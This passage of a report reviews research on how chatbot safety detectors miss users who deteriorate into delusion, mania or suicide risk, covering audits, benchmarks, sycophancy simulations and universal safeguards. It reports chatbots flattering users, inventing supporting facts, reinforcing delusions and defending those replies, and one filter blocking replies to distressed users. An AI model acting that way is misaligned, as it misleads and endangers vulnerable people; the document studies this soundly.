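Without the conversation history, GPT-5.2 often treated Lee's messages as philosophy or metaphor, and it suggested some experiments when he wanted to test the simulation. With 50 turns of history, it refused the same request and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed and reinforcing themselves. The message was identical, so the extra evidence of danger must have come from the earlier turns.

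The two studies may not conflict. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came with the first 50 turns, and Claude's safety score slipped back to 2.47 with the full history. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 usually had many messages of context before the team added more. Some history may help a model recognise a delusion, while much more may lead the model to go along with it. But the studies used different models, users and measures, so this is only a plausible reading.

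Nicholls and colleagues used a single invented user, who was already depressed, and collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history. They ran the tests in December 2025, so the scores are now mainly useful for showing how differently models can treat the same history.

Given the full conversation history, Gemini 3 Pro mostly went along with Lee's beliefs. But when the team revealed that the conversation was a test and asked Gemini to assess it, Gemini's assessment identified the signs of a crisis and its own part in reinforcing the delusions. GPT-4o's assessment defended its earlier replies. A separate general-purpose model that reviews the transcript might therefore detect a danger that the chatbot doesn't act on, but only if it is good enough at judging such material.

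### Whether a spiral needs an existing illness

Someone could become certain of a falsehood without being ill or reasoning badly, according to a mathematical argument by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026). In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they simulated a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She wants to know which of two claims is true, such as "vaccines are safe" or "vaccines are dangerous", and starts by giving each a 50% probability.

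Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim as often as she believes it.
2. The chatbot looks at two new facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully.
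4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot always picked at random.

Every reply that supports the false claim multiplies the user's odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The first raises her confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%, and once replies supporting it outnumber those supporting the truth by 12, her confidence is above 99%. As she becomes more convinced, she states the false claim more often, which gives a flattering chatbot more chances to confirm it.

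Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery and counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened without flattery. It was significantly more common even when the chatbot flattered the user only 10% of the time, and half of the users spiralled when it always did. For comparison, they cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of cases.

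Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. A fact picked at random has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim. If the chatbot can choose between two independent facts, the chance that at least one supports the claim is 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

Warning the user also helped only partly. The team simulated a user who knew the chatbot might flatter her and who estimated from its replies how often it did. She still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, the flattery became obvious and she discounted it. Flattery was harder for her to detect when the chatbot used only true facts.

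At least under these assumptions, a person can become falsely certain without being ill, but it doesn't follow that a healthy person can become psychotic or manic this way. The simulated user has no body, so she can't lose sleep or become elated, and she has no friends or other sources to correct her. Real cases are also harder to interpret. The paper opens with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He also took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, so we can't separate the effects of flattery and the drug in his case.

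The even starting odds are the most questionable assumption. If the user began 99% sure of the truth, she would need a surplus of 23 misleading replies instead of 12. At first, she would also state the false claim in only one message in 100, so a flattering chatbot would nearly always confirm the truth. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. Few people start out thinking it as likely as not that they have discovered a law governing every network. Joan might still come to believe she has, through a series of smaller questions that each seem open, starting with whether the pattern in her routes means anything.

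In the same model, a single message also gives a detector little evidence. A user who is 99% sure of the false claim states it 99% of the time, while an undecided user states it half the time, so the convinced user is only about twice as likely to state it in any one message. The convinced user is over 900 times as likely to state it ten times in a row. Even that would show only that the user is convinced, which is also true of someone who has made a real discovery.

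## How missed cases are counted in deployed chatbots

A company can count its detector's false alarms by reading the conversations the detector flagged. Missed cases are harder to count because they are among the conversations nobody had a reason to read. Nothing that Joan, the invented route planner, wrote in four weeks crossed the detector's threshold, so her chats would go unread, along with millions of harmless ones.

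### Verification bias

*Verification bias* is the error that arises when researchers check mainly flagged cases against the truth. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the detector flagged 170, including 80 of the 100 in real trouble. Its true sensitivity was 80%, but a company could arrive at very different figures:

| What the company checks | True cases flagged | Misses counted | Apparent sensitivity |
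|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 170 flagged people | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| The flagged people and a random tenth of the other 830 | 80 | 2 | 98% |
| The same people, counting each miss ten times | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The last row corrects the bias by counting each unflagged person in the sample as ten. The correction is right only on average. A random tenth of the unflagged people would include none of the 20 misses about one time in eight, and if it included five, the corrected sensitivity would be 62%.

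Cerebral's reported sensitivity has this weakness. Chatbot companies can hear about misses from relatives, journalists and lawyers. These reports show that misses happen, but not how many go unreported.

### How many people someone has to check

Finding no misses in a small sample is weak evidence that there are none. If a share *p* of all conversations are misses, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is roughly

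*p* = 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 600 checks without a miss, for example, the 95% upper bound is 3/600, or 0.5%.

This is a bound on misses as a share of all conversations, which is easy to confuse with the share of true cases that the detector misses. The difference matters a lot when cases are rare. If 0.07% of users are in trouble, as OpenAI estimated for psychosis and mania, a random sample of 600 users contains 0.42 cases on average, and about two in three such samples contain none. A detector that never flagged anyone would usually pass this check, and its true miss rate, 0.07% of users, is well below the 0.5% bound.

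To say something useful about sensitivity, researchers need many true cases. If a detector caught all of 100 cases, the rule of three would put its miss rate among true cases below about 3%. Finding 100 cases by random checks would take a great many people, especially if the cases have to come from users without a psychiatric history:

| Whose cases the researchers need | Random users to check for 100 cases |
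|---|---|
| All users | about 143,000 |
| Users without a history, if they make up 60% of cases | about 238,000 |
| Users without a history, if they make up 11% of cases | about 1.3 million |

At half an hour per person, the first row alone would keep one clinician busy for about 40 years.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

A second detector can reduce this work by picking out the unflagged conversations most worth reviewing. In *Beyond Simulations* (first released in January 2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues used this method on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work.

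The chatbot Ash has two layers of protection against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot can recognise danger and give a crisis line number. A separate classifier checks the user's messages and, if it detects a risk, shows a banner with crisis resources. The team drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model judge read each conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier hadn't.

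| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier, so not reviewed | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed risk that the classifier missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Of these, chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

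The classifier missed 80 conversations with a confirmed risk, but the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier detected nothing, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered help.

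All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" as the conversation ended. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, the chatbot calmed a user who wanted to cut herself but didn't offer her any resources, though she had received some a week earlier.

The audit doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity directly, because nobody checked the 456 conversations that both tools flagged. If every one of them contained a real risk, the classifier caught 456 of 536 cases, or 85%. If only half did, it caught 74%. These figures cover only conversations that the judge flagged, and the judge could have missed cases too.

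To check the judge, clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing either tool's results. They found a risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, so it could be missing almost half of cases.

The random sample also suggests that the classifier's sensitivity was below 85%. Six cases in 600 would mean about 200 in the full 20,000. If the classifier missed at least 80 of those, its sensitivity was at most about 60%. This estimate is rough, because the sample is also compatible with as many as 430 cases in the full set, in which case sensitivity could be as high as about 81%.

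How serious the three failures look depends on the denominator:

| Three failures as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 conversations the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| The 80 confirmed cases the classifier missed | 3.75% |

The paper highlights a failure rate of 0.38%, which is a share of all 800 conversations. Yet its methods define the main measure as a share of confirmed risk conversations, and the 800 include 264 that psychologists judged harmless and 456 that they didn't read. The 3.75% figure, which counts only confirmed risk conversations, better reflects how often the chatbot fails once the classifier has missed a case. It would be too high as a failure rate for the whole system, because it leaves out everyone who saw a banner.

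Stamatis and colleagues allow for cases that the judge missed by dividing the three failures by the judge's lowest plausible sensitivity, 54%, which gives about 5.5 failures. This assumes that the chatbot fails no more often in conversations the judge missed than in those it flagged. This may not hold, because the judge and the chatbot are both language models, and the chatbot may well miss the same indirect remarks that the judge does.

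### Why an app for people seeking help is a poor guide

Ash's users open the app to talk about how they feel. About 1% of conversations in the random sample contained a suicide or self-harm risk, whereas OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The first rate is per conversation and the second is per user, but risk is plausibly much more common on Ash. As a result, 600 conversations were enough to find a handful of cases, while a sample of that size from a general chatbot might contain none.

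The developers also trained Ash's classifier on messages from real use of the app, and the chatbot on psychotherapy records. Both therefore handle messages from people similar to those in their training data, an advantage that a general chatbot may lack with ordinary users. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree to share such conversations may be more trusting or more distressed than other users.

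Joan would have no reason to download Ash. Even if she did, we couldn't tell from the audit whether Ash would detect her condition, because the audit covered only suicide and self-harm. The team says that delusions and mania would need their own instructions for the judge and a separate check by clinicians. Some of Ash's users may have no psychiatric history, but the audit doesn't compare them with other users.

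### OpenAI's hard cases

Most other evidence about chatbots comes from tests with invented or selected conversations. OpenAI uses these tests partly because real cases are rare. In October 2025 it said it had chosen examples likely to draw bad replies, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its new mental health test around cases its existing models handled badly. The share of acceptable replies on that test rose from 27.3% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92.6% for the October version.

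The remaining 7.4% isn't a miss rate, because the test grades the chatbot's replies, not whether a detector raised a flag. A chatbot could give a safe reply to someone whose condition no detector had flagged. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

A test built from a model's failures also exaggerates later progress, as the original chatbots' scores in DelusionEval did. Failures on OpenAI's test fell by about 90%, but OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65% in difficult mental health conversations in actual traffic.

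Even the traffic figure may have verification bias, because OpenAI can grade replies only in the conversations its system identifies as relevant. Suppose the system finds half of the relevant conversations, and replies in the other half haven't improved. If failures were equally common in both halves at first, the real reduction would be half the reported one, or about 33%. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which further limits the figure's precision.

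Someone also has to recognise a bad reply before it can become a test case. If everyone who saw Joan's chats took her for an enthusiast, nobody would add those chats to the test. OpenAI's published example of a delusional user starts after "many earlier messages", when the user already believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI also reports more than 95% reliability on a separate set of long conversations based on real scenarios, but it doesn't say whether any of those users were well at the start.

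### Simulated users

VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, uses a language model to play the user. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* with ten profiles of people discussing their mental health with a chatbot. An early version of the simulated users was too direct to be realistic. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) increased the number of profiles to 100 in *VERA-MH*, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and ten at no risk. They recommend running two conversations of up to 30 turns for each profile. Another language model then grades the chatbot by working through up to 35 questions.

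Because the designers choose each user's risk level in advance, they know who is in danger without relying on a detector. This could eliminate verification bias, but the scoring method loses some of that benefit. When the grading model detects no sign of risk, it marks the conversation "not relevant", and the main percentages exclude it. A high-risk user who never hints at suicide is therefore left out of the results instead of counted as a miss. This is reasonable because a chatbot can't respond to something the user never reveals, but it means the results can't serve as a miss rate. Belli and colleagues also say the detection score shouldn't be read on its own as a measure of accuracy. The test excludes pop-ups and human review, so it can't measure a company's whole system.

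The simulated users' messages may also not match their assigned risk levels. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version. The clinicians largely agreed about how safe the chatbots' replies were (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the grading model agreed well with their consensus (0.81). The clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the users seemed and how well the conversations reflected the intended risk.

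None of VERA-MH's users is designed to start well and deteriorate. Each has a single risk level, and each conversation starts without memory of earlier ones. A user may reveal suicidal thoughts only after many turns, but this tests whether the chatbot detects a late disclosure rather than a change in the person.

Other tests also simulate users who are already vulnerable. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes 30 simulated users, each with one of five vulnerabilities such as psychosis or mania, in conversations of at most ten turns. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide one at a time. Five of the seven were forms of psychiatric history: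 a hospital stay, a suicide attempt, suicidal thoughts, self-harm and a diagnosis of depression. A user without such a history could show only the other two, hopelessness and stressful events.

The nonprofit Transluce used information from real conversations to make its simulated users more lifelike. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, though not the chats themselves. Transluce then simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Patterns from real chats improve on pure invention, but they may still leave out people like Joan if the companies' scans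 don't detect that such people are in trouble.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test in which trained psychologists hold longer conversations with chatbots. Clinicians write the scenarios, which include both explicit and subtle signs of risk. Mpathic, the company behind the test, also earns money by advising the leading labs on such conversations.

### Tests in which the user starts well

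At least two tests include a user's decline. *The Psychogenic Machine* describes AI psychosis as developing in four phases, and the first often starts with an everyday task. That phase lasts only three turns, and the user may already have a hidden vulnerability.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, went further. They took 18 reported cases of serious harm and varied the users' age, gender and income to create 2,160 scenarios. Each starts with one or two ordinary messages and then moves through three to five stages of a worsening condition. One simulated child begins by telling the chatbot about her puppy and ends up threatening to smash her iPad if it doesn't come back. GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made further harm less likely, and these are the percentages that did:

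| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.4% | 86.7% | 89.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 53.9% | 63.7% | 67.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.9% | 44.3% | 46.1% | 48.5% |
| Euryale, a role-playing model | 26.0% | 26.4% | 26.3% | 26.8% |

Three of the four models did clearly better as the signs became more obvious. GPT-5's replies failed to help in about 24% of cases at the first stage but 7% at the fourth. A test that started at the fourth stage would have made GPT-5 look much safer than it was for people whose trouble was just beginning.

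The grading may exaggerate the early failures. The team gave the grader, GPT-5-mini, a description of each scenario, including its expected outcome, but not the earlier messages. A friendly reply to a child who is pleased that the chatbot remembered her puppy's name looks worse when the grader has been told the expected outcome. The team didn't grade replies to the ordinary opening messages, so the results don't show how many false alarms a more cautious model would raise.

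The scenarios also resemble patients' illnesses more than they resemble Joan's. The psychosis stages come from research on people at clinical high risk, who often become ill slowly. Mania isn't one of the six conditions. A healthy period of one or two messages is far too short for a detector to learn what is normal for a user, which took Joan's invented detector a week.

### Recognising a crisis but not referring the user

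Missed detection can't explain every failure. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME magazine article, describes new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at directing people to help. DistressBench, published the same month, found a similar pattern. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising a crisis, 70.3% for offering practical resources and 46.0% for calming the situation.

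Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations in which a model recognised the crisis but left out a step towards help. In 77% of them, the model still named a crisis line or emergency service. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, the model had offered some route to help earlier but left it out of its final reply, the only reply the study counted.

But incomplete recognition was also common. The study ran 25 models three times each on 713 scenarios that tested both steps, producing about 53,500 graded conversations. Models met every recognition criterion in 36,337 of these (68%) and failed at least one in the other 17,000 or so. In some of those failures, the model may have shown that it understood the crisis without naming it. Clinicians disagreed more about recognition than about anything else they graded, because the criteria left open whether a reply had to name the user's distress.

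One model's safety filter failed differently, by blocking the reply completely in 7.5% of conversations, which left those users without help. It blocked replies in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide, so it was evidently reacting to the wrong signal.

These results are good evidence that companies need to improve their chatbots' responses as well as their detectors, but weaker evidence that chatbots recognise ordinary users who deteriorate. Every conversation in the main test is about suicide or self-harm, and nearly all the longer ones have three user messages, which stay the same whatever the chatbot replies. A model could do very well on these conversations and still fail to detect a user deteriorating over four weeks of messages about delivery routes.

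Longer tests would also need a better way to decide when a miss begins. When clinicians graded each turn of a conversation separately, they agreed at close to chance level (a kappa of 0.03), compared with 0.64 when the same clinicians graded only the final reply, so Rein and colleagues dropped their analysis of individual turns.

### Measuring misses by psychiatric history

Neither the Ash audit nor any of these tests reports a detector's miss rate separately for users with and without a psychiatric history. VERA-MH could provide a rough comparison, because it assigned a history of suicidal thoughts at random among simulated users at each level of risk. But the comparison would only cover messages written by a language model, and real people may write quite differently.

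A better study would look for true cases without using the detector. Measuring sensitivity doesn't require a random sample of healthy users, so researchers could start with new clinic patients, as in the comparison of chat logs proposed earlier. The company would then report what its detector had flagged at the time. Running the current detector on old logs could give different results, because the company may have changed the model or its threshold since then. With about 80 true cases in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% sensitivity.

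To include people who never seek care, researchers would also need a sample of ordinary users. Suppose 200,000 users enroll and report their psychiatric history at the start. At a base rate of 0.07%, about 140 of them would be in trouble. The company's detector and a looser second tool flag 12,000 people, and clinicians assess all of them and a random 3,000 of the other 188,000.

If the clinicians found one case among the 3,000, it would represent about 63 missed cases in the full sample. If they found none, there could still be up to 188 by the rule of three, more than the 140 cases expected in total. The people both tools classify as healthy would therefore account for most of the uncertainty, even though each is very unlikely to be ill.

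Checking more chats at random would reduce this uncertainty only slowly. It would be cheaper to ask all 200,000 people and, with their permission, a relative a few questions each month about sleep, spending, hospital visits and contact with the police. Clinicians could then interview anyone whose answers were worrying, whatever their messages looked like. If Joan described her month as the best of her life, her sister could still report that she had stopped sleeping.

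## Ways to reduce the misses and what they cost

Companies could train their detectors on better examples, score conversations differently, or change the chatbot for all users so that less depends on detection. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies separately on people with no known psychiatric history. The evidence comes from forum users, simulated users and general volunteers.

### Ordinary conversations and symptom questionnaires

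If the training examples leave out people like Joan, the invented route planner, the obvious remedy is to add conversations from ordinary traffic, including ones the detector didn't flag. The detector would learn what weeks of spreadsheet questions normally look like, and clinicians who read the conversations might find warning signs nobody thought to label.

The reading costs the most. Suppose a company trains on 700 patients and a million ordinary users it assumes are well. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, about 700 of the million would show signs of psychosis or mania, so half the true cases in the training data would have the wrong label. Joan would be one of the mislabeled cases, and her messages would train the detector to treat a month like hers as harmless. The company could correct some of these labels by asking users and relatives follow-up questions, if they agreed to answer.

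Another approach keeps the data from at-risk people but restricts what a model can learn from it. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, used the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that clinicians use to screen for depression. They trained nine classifiers, each to detect one symptom in a post, such as fatigue or low mood. A further model used only the nine symptom scores to classify the writer as depressed or not, so it couldn't rely on the writer's favourite topics as a shortcut.

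The team compared this design with an unconstrained model that could use anything in the text. They trained both models on text by members of a Reddit depression forum and users of a general question forum, then tested them on two other Reddit datasets where the depressed users had reported a diagnosis. F1 combines precision and sensitivity.

| Tested on | F1, unconstrained | F1, symptom scores | AUC, unconstrained | AUC, symptom scores |
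|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of forum data | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| RSDD, a large self-report dataset | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| eRisk, a small self-report dataset | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The unconstrained model did better on familiar data but much worse on other data. On RSDD, the symptom model also ranked people by risk better. On eRisk, the two models ranked people almost equally well, so most of the difference in F1 probably came from a badly set threshold, which a company could fix without a questionnaire.

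The advantage also depended on the training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on either of the self-report datasets instead, the two designs differed by at most 0.06 in F1, and the unconstrained model was slightly ahead in two of the four transfer tests. A much cruder method that only counted phrases such as "can't sleep" matched the symptom model's 0.35 on RSDD.

The questionnaire-based system still depended on data from at-risk people. When the team removed posts from mental health forums from the symptom classifiers' training data, the classifiers' F1 fell by nearly 0.23 on average. Rizwan and colleagues later repaired a similar classifier largely by adding a general-purpose language model. Such a model can use a questionnaire as its instructions, so the 2022 design is now mostly of historical interest.

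The PHQ-9 covers depression and asks about trouble sleeping, whereas Joan sleeps two hours and feels wonderful. A mania questionnaire would suit her better, but there seems to be no similar transfer test for mania.

### Comparing users with their own past

None of Joan's messages crossed the detector's threshold, but by the fourth week her average score was far above where it started. A detector that measured this rise could catch people whose usual signs are too mild to cross a shared threshold.

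Researchers are developing this idea for other conditions. In *PersonaDrift*, Lai and Mihailidis (2025) simulated 60 days of messages from people with dementia, based on interviews with caregivers. Simple statistics could often detect a loss of emotional tone in users whose tone normally varied little. Drifting off topic was harder to detect and required a model that tracked each user over time. Joan's change from fuel costs to a law of nature looks more like drifting off topic.

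*OAK-Mind* (2026) uses language models to compare phone and wearable data from two periods and infer whether someone's depression or anxiety has improved, stayed the same or worsened. Such data might show that Joan had stopped sleeping even if she never mentioned it. But the method starts from a questionnaire the person has filled in, and a chatbot company usually has neither the questionnaire nor the sensor data.

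*Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment* (2026) points out that a personal baseline describes how a person behaved before, which may not be how they behave when healthy. If someone opens an account while manic, the detector will treat mania as normal. Comparing chats only with earlier chats of the same kind, such as work chats with work chats, makes the baseline more specific but leaves fewer observations for each comparison.

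People also change for harmless reasons. Suppose that in any week, 2% of users are starting a novel, a new job or another absorbing project, and their scores rise as much as Joan's did. That is 20,000 people in every million, compared with 700 true cases. Even if the detector caught all 700, only about 3% of the people it flagged would be true cases. A change from someone's own baseline could add to other evidence, such as lost sleep and grand plans, but is too weak to justify an alert by itself.

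### Scoring whole conversations

Giving a classifier more of the conversation helps when the signs are spread over many messages. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI's internal tests found that its safety summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations. Its updates improved them by 50% in long single conversations about the same subjects. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%, so these figures don't show how many failures remain. They also measure ChatGPT's replies in acute situations, not whether a detector notices a gradual change.

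*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) comes closer to Joan's situation because some of its scripted conversations begin without a crisis. It scored chatbots from 0 to 10 on how well they detected a crisis at each of ten turns. In one conversation, a lonely retiree gradually becomes dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score fell from 10.0 at the first turn, when there was nothing to detect, to 4.0 at the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. In another, when a user worried about losing a job began to mention sleeping pills and sound resigned, GPT-4o scored 6.4 and GPT-5-mini scored 8.6.

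Newer models may therefore be better at following a conversation that goes bad late. But ten turns is much shorter than Joan's four weeks of messages, and these users showed loneliness or despair, while Joan shows neither.

A reviewing model can also read more than it is asked to judge. Stamatis and colleagues told the model reviewing Ash's conversations that "patterns, trajectory, and cumulative weight matter enormously", but they gave it summaries of earlier sessions only as background and asked it to rate the current session alone. To catch a decline like Joan's, a company would have to ask the model whether the sessions were changing over time.

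A model will miss some cases however much text it reads. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. It proposes asking users after a chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, then finding out how they slept. Frequent questions about sleep and certainty would annoy many people who are well. The paper also calls for tests of users who have no apparent vulnerability at the start, which are the tests that would matter most for Joan.

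### Monitoring the chatbot's replies

A company can also run a classifier on what its chatbot writes. This helps when the user's messages contain few recognisable signs, and it doesn't require knowing the user's history. If the chatbot tells Joan that her route pattern will change physics, the reply is a problem whether or not she is ill.

Acting early matters because Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot's earlier replies were the strongest influence sustaining delusions. One bad reply can therefore make later ones worse even if the user adds nothing new.

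*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* tested an early correction on simulated users. A language model rated each chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). When a reply first scored 7 or higher, the researchers replaced it with a safer version and continued the conversation. For comparison, they also continued the original conversation unchanged. Over the next five turns, replies in the corrected conversations scored about 0.4 points lower than those in the originals, and the benefit showed no clear sign of fading. This is a small improvement on a ten-point scale, so one correction probably would not end a spiral.

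The study also simulated psychologically healthy adults, and the chatbots' replies to them were significantly less concerning. This suggests that a monitor would interrupt healthy users less often. But the healthy users stayed healthy, so the comparison can't show whether a monitor would catch someone who starts well and becomes ill. Clinicians disagreed about which replies were concerning. Their ratings correlated at only 0.41 with each other's and at 0.49 with the model's.

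Another option is to warn the chatbot about the user. *AI Psychosis* tested this with simulated users based on posts by frequent contributors to Reddit communities about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. A classifier scored each user message for delusion-related language, from 0 to 1. In ordinary conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn. When the researchers included the latest score in the chatbot's instructions, the score fell by about 0.02 per turn. Two smaller models showed the same reversal.

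This is encouraging for people who already write that way. But the classifier's negative examples came from forums on subjects such as engineering, physics and cooking, and its low-scoring examples include technical, task-oriented reasoning. Joan's messages about routes and networks could therefore score low even as they became delusional. Simulated users from those everyday forums showed no rise, so the method had no decline to prevent among them.

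### Safeguards for everyone

Nielssen and colleagues argue for universal precautions in psychiatric care, partly because most suicides in Pokorny's study came from his low-risk group. Most patients whom a test labels high-risk will never die by suicide, so any measure reserved for them must be effective and mild enough to be fair to those wrongly flagged. But they say it is hard to justify denying an effective, mild measure to low-risk patients. Their examples of universal precautions include safer hospital wards, treatment for every patient in the weeks after discharge, and safety planning in emergency departments.

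A chatbot company could apply the same reasoning to flattery, break reminders and how its chatbot responds to unfounded beliefs. Joan would benefit even if no detector flagged her. Suppose a detector catches 366 of 700 cases, as in the earlier invented example at 99% specificity, and the company's response prevents serious harm in 30% of the cases caught. That would help 110 people, including 47 without a psychiatric history. A measure that lowered everyone's risk by only 16% would help 112, including 67 without a history.

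But the argument is weaker for chatbots than for hospitals. Even the low-risk patients in Nielssen and colleagues' paper were in much more danger than the general public. The paper cites a Danish study in which psychiatric inpatients died by suicide at 72 times the general rate. Most chatbot users are in little danger, so each person who accepts a small burden benefits far less. Someone planning suicide tonight also needs a person to intervene, and general safeguards such as break reminders are a poor substitute for that. Olisaeloka and colleagues therefore recommend break prompts and sleep nudges alongside crisis detection and quick access to human support.

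ChatGPT already shows break reminders during long sessions, but session length may be the wrong trigger. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who felt dependent on chatbots used them more often than others, but their sessions weren't significantly longer. The 19 harmed users' conversations were typically short too, so many might never have triggered a reminder.

Some laws require chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) describes a New York law that requires companion chatbots to do this at least every three hours. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, objects that there is no clear evidence that such reminders prevent attachment. People often already know that the chatbot isn't human. One of the harmed users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*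 wrote "you're just an AI" while explaining why a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight. In UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human. She and a colleague also warn that reminders could distress isolated people. These are reasons for doubt, but only a trial could show whether the reminders do more harm than good.

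The evidence on flattery is stronger. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a flattering or a more balanced chatbot. Those who got flattery rated their own behaviour 1.04 points more right and their willingness to repair the conflict 0.49 points lower. The effects were larger in the other experiment, where people read a single reply about a hypothetical dilemma.

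*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested people on finding a hidden rule. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer. Both studies show that flattery can distort the judgement of volunteers who were not selected for illness. Neither study measured psychosis, mania or lasting harm.

A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose some users to a competitor, possibly including those who most need to hear disagreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a majority of participants who were given a choice picked a flattering chatbot over more balanced ones. They preferred it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better.

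OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress. In DelusionEval's replayed conversations, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, which suggests that training can help a lot. This safeguard doesn't require a diagnosis of the user, but the chatbot must recognise that a belief is unfounded, which is hard when Joan reaches hers through a series of reasonable questions. A chatbot that doubted every surprising idea would also be tiresome for scientists, novelists and religious users.

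Ending the conversation is the bluntest measure. Microsoft temporarily capped the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long conversations strayed from the intended tone. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that abrupt endings may also do harm. In psychotherapy, patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and on crisis lines a lost connection can interrupt someone who is calming down. Neither finding proves that a chatbot's refusal does the same harm.

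No published trial seems to have measured whether any of these safeguards prevents serious illness or suicide. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest relevant experiment, a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different types of conversation. The trial detected no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. It didn't test flattery or reminders, and it was far too small to detect rare harms, because fewer than one case would be expected among 981 people at a rate of 0.07%.

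### What a threshold should cost

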